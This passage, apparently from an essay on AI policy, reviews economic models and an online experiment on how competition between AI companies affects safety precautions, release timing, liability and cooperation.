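| Everyone's | 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 6 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 6 | 8% | 19% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut its precautions that an uninformed team lacks. Extra teams reduce the risk in only one row, where each team knows its own capability and *μ* is 6. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

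Emery-Xu, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about shared information. Competitors who know each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they are close. Overall, the race is less risky when everyone knows everyone's capabilities than when each competitor knows only its own, unless a small advantage makes winning very likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume an extreme version of that exception, in which the competitor with the highest score always wins.

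In both models, the information is about competitors' capabilities, while a system card also describes precautions. Neither result is therefore an argument against system cards or outside evaluators. But one report can reveal both capabilities and precautions, and METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before may have worried competitors as well as the public.

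It is hard to say what value of *μ* fits AI. A company with far more chips and better researchers won't lose its lead by testing a model for another two weeks. But OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 only 23 days after Google launched Gemini 3, so a few weeks of testing could decide which of two leading companies has the better model on sale. The smaller value seems to fit better, at least among the leaders.

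### Releasing first or waiting for a rival

Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single contest with one winner. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study a market more like an ordinary one, where a second company can still sell its product after the first has launched. Two identical companies can each release their technology in the first of two periods, wait until the second, or never release it. A company that waits uses the first period for testing, but neither company can make the technology safer.

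The model has five main quantities:

- *λ* is the chance that a company's technology is unsafe.
- *L* is the liability a company pays if its technology causes a catastrophe. A safe technology that has the whole market to itself earns a profit of 1 per period.
- *β* is the chance that testing detects an unsafe technology. Testing never raises a false alarm.
- *ρ* is how closely the two companies' risks are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (either both technologies are safe or neither is).
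- *k* is the share of the market that a company keeps if it releases a safe technology first and its rival follows. It lies between ½ and 1, and *k* − ½ measures the first-mover advantage.

An unsafe technology always causes a catastrophe in the period when the company releases it. The company can then withdraw it, which prevents further harm. If both companies release at the same time, they split the market equally, and each gets half the profit or pays half the liability it would have had alone.

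The simplest case has perfect tests, so *β* is 1. In the first period, the expected profit from releasing is (1 − *λ*) − *λL*. Choi and colleagues assume that this is negative, so the companies would earn more in total if both waited for their test results. But releasing first also brings an expected gain in the second period. If the two periods count equally, this gain is the first-mover advantage multiplied by the chance that both technologies are safe, because a rival whose technology is unsafe never enters the market and so takes no share of it.

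A company will release early whatever its rival does if this gain exceeds the expected loss. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, each company will release early only if it expects the other to do so, because releasing together halves each company's loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the gain is less than half the loss, both companies wait.

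For example, suppose there is a 55% chance that each technology is unsafe and the liability is 1. Releasing early then has an expected loss of 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.1.

| First mover's share (*k*) | Relation between the risks (*ρ*) | Chance that both are safe | Gain from being first | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | Both wait |
| 70% | 1 | 45% | 0.09 | Both wait or both release |
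| 80% | 1 | 45% | 0.135 | Both release |

When companies use similar technology, a company whose product is safe is more likely to face a rival whose product is also safe, which makes early release more tempting. Leading AI companies use similar methods, so their models may well share faults.

The size of the first-mover advantage is harder to judge. Choi and colleagues point out that early users provide data for improving a model, that customers find it inconvenient to switch once a product has adapted to their habits, and that a company with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster. They also cite research suggesting that user data gives a smaller advantage in some settings. A company's beliefs about the advantage may matter more than its actual size, because a manager who thinks, as Schillace did at Microsoft, that a few weeks' lead can be enough will hurry even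 if rivals could catch up later.

Competition has the opposite effect when tests are poor and a rival's release would teach a company more. Suppose the two technologies carry exactly the same risk, with a 60% chance that both are unsafe. Tests catch 75% of unsafe technologies, the first mover keeps 60% of the market, and the liability is again 1. The model gives these expected profits:

- If both companies release early, each expects 0.10.
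- If both wait, each expects about 0.07.
- If only one releases early, it expects 0.04, and the one that waits expects 0.16.

Both companies would earn more by releasing together than by waiting together. But neither wants to go first, because the one that waits can learn for certain from the other's release whether its own technology is safe. So both wait and rely on their imperfect tests. Before ChatGPT, Google held back its chatbots, somewhat like the company that waits, though apparently not to learn from OpenAI.

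Choi and colleagues call this outcome too little early release because they compare it with what would maximise the companies' combined profits. If a catastrophe would harm society enough and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when both companies wait, so their reluctance to go first protects the public.

As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the main problem generally changes from releasing too soon to waiting for a rival. With a liability of 1 and equally important periods, no company releases early once that chance is above about 73%, whether or not the companies compete.

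The assumption that a company can withdraw an unsafe product fits ChatGPT but not open-weight models. One of the remedies that Choi and colleagues suggest is public support for open-weight AI. This would reduce the advantage of releasing first, but it would also increase the number of models that cannot be withdrawn.

Even a monopolist may release too early if it pays for only a small part of the harm. Choi and colleagues calculate that the right liability is *D* / (1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm to society and *C* is the benefit to consumers as a multiple of the company's profit. If consumers gain as much as the company earns, it should pay half the total harm. Dividing by 1 + *C* accounts for the company receiving only part of the benefit. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so this liability may be impossible to collect for the worst catastrophes. Choi and colleagues think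 direct regulation may be justified where policymakers can't do much about the causes of a race, particularly when fear of missing out is one of them.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

A company can also make its technology safer by spending more on safety, an option Choi and colleagues leave out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI causes an existential disaster but delays its arrival.

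In this model, when more companies split the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of what it has to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Keeping the total fixed separates the effect of more competitors from the effect of more money. In practice, a new competitor often brings new investment, so its effect on safety could be different.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a company only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size the expected value is negative, yet companies still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it took part. If others are racing, it may therefore as well try to win.

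Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs every company 20, and otherwise earns the winner 10. The winner's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out can expect −8, so it would rather build AGI first.

The critical size also determines whether giving companies more resources makes AGI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. They also reduce the risk of disaster if the market is below the critical size, because companies use some of them for safety, but they increase the risk if the market is above it. Limiting every company's access to chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous if there are only a few developers, even though it would give the world more time.

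A company can slow this race by credibly committing to caution. Competitors that believe the commitment have less reason to fear being overtaken, so they can also shift resources towards safety, and all the companies may end up better off. Anthropic argued almost the opposite when it weakened its promise to pause, saying that careless developers would set the pace if it stopped.

Each argument could be right about a different kind of rival. A competitor that fears disaster but is racing to avoid losing may slow down when the pressure eases, while one that thinks the danger is exaggerated may take the lead. An earlier model by one of the three researchers, Polborn (2025), fits Anthropic's concern better, because in it the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium.

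The two models also differ on how many competitors are safest. In the earlier model, a race is dangerous only if it has at least two players, but players become less reckless as more join. The case for merging AI companies to improve safety therefore depends on which model is closer to reality. Mergers would also leave customers with less choice.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a different explanation of why AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on faster progress. A company may prefer a slower race but be unable to slow down alone, so it can gain from a rule that also binds its rivals. A call for regulation therefore isn't hypocritical just because the company making it is still racing. The same company could also want rules that keep out smaller competitors, as large companies are accused of doing.

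### An experiment with 338 people

Real people may not behave like the companies in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this online by pairing participants and asking each to play a technology company.

In every round, each of the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or the players split the prize if they tied.

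A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the race. Fernández Domingos and Han set a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% for each pair, and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing their earnings. Players who tied also faced this risk, but losers did not.

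Under these rules, choosing Unsafe at least once was very tempting. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round turned a tie into a win and doubled the prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that round added less than a 7% chance of losing everything.

The results did not support the main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance. In the 338 people they analysed, the share of Unsafe choices after the first round was about 56% whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The researchers had expected people to choose Safe more often at 90%. People's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict who would choose Unsafe, which was also contrary to their predictions.

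Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. People in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two. This was reasonable under the rules, because over nine rounds two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each after allowing for the risk, while two who always chose Safe would get 59. With a maximum risk of 60%, players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 units each.

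In 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, the clearest other pattern was that people tended to copy their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so roughly doubled, for example from a 50% chance to about 67%. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals follows similar logic.

Part of this pattern may exist because some pairs were less cautious than others throughout the race. In another analysis in the study, which allows for such differences, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds by about a third, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

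The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggested the opposite, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. The prediction about falling behind is worth testing in an experiment designed to do so.

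To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who imitate successful strategies. With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. This shows how copying could survive in a race. But the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had behaved, so the simulation isn't independent evidence for their explanation.

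Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition itself changed behaviour. A comparison with people developing the technology alone would help. The participants were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, playing for a few pounds. Executives have more information and far more at stake, and they need the agreement of boards, investors and staff.

The most important difference from AI is that an unlucky winner in the experiment lost their own money and harmed nobody else. People might take more risks if the harm fell on strangers, or fewer if they felt responsible for those strangers, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

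### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe safety in AI as a collective action problem. Companies may all prefer everyone to be careful, yet each may gain by being less careful than the rest. Askell and her colleagues argue that several factors make cooperation more likely in such problems, and that companies can use these factors to find ways to work together.

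When a company decides whether to take a costly precaution that it hopes others will take too, the answer depends on five things:

1. how confident it is that the others will do the same
2. how much it gains if everyone takes the precaution
3. how much it loses if it takes the precaution alone
4. how much it gains by skipping the precaution while others take it
5. how bad the result is for the company if nobody takes it.

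The AI industry comes closest to meeting the last condition, at least for the worst dangers. A disaster large enough to disrupt the whole world would hurt every developer, as the models of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita assume. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently take this possibility seriously. Smaller harms fall mostly on other people, so they give developers much less reason to cooperate.

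Companies would also gain if all of them were careful, because each could test for longer without falling behind. But they disagree about how much testing is worth the delay. Zuckerberg, for instance, has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. A company that sees little danger will see little benefit in cooperating to avoid it.

How much a company is set back by being careful alone depends on the precaution. It can add safeguards like Anthropic's classifiers without waiting for its rivals. A long pause sets it back much more when competitors are only weeks or months behind. It makes sense for companies to begin cooperating on the precautions that set them back least, although these may not be enough for the most dangerous models.

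How much a company gains by skipping a precaution depends largely on the advantage of being first. Google recovered from a late start in chatbots, which suggests that being first isn't always decisive. The advantage could grow if AI speeds up AI research, since a company that got ahead could use its models to stay there. Cooperation may therefore become harder when it is most needed.

Confidence in rivals is the condition companies can most easily improve, by making their promises possible to check. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators were narrower than Altman's pledge, which gives its competitors less reason to rely on the next pledge. Checks by embedded evaluators would do most to reassure companies that want to be careful but fear being the only ones. They would do much less to change the behavior of a company that would rather race.
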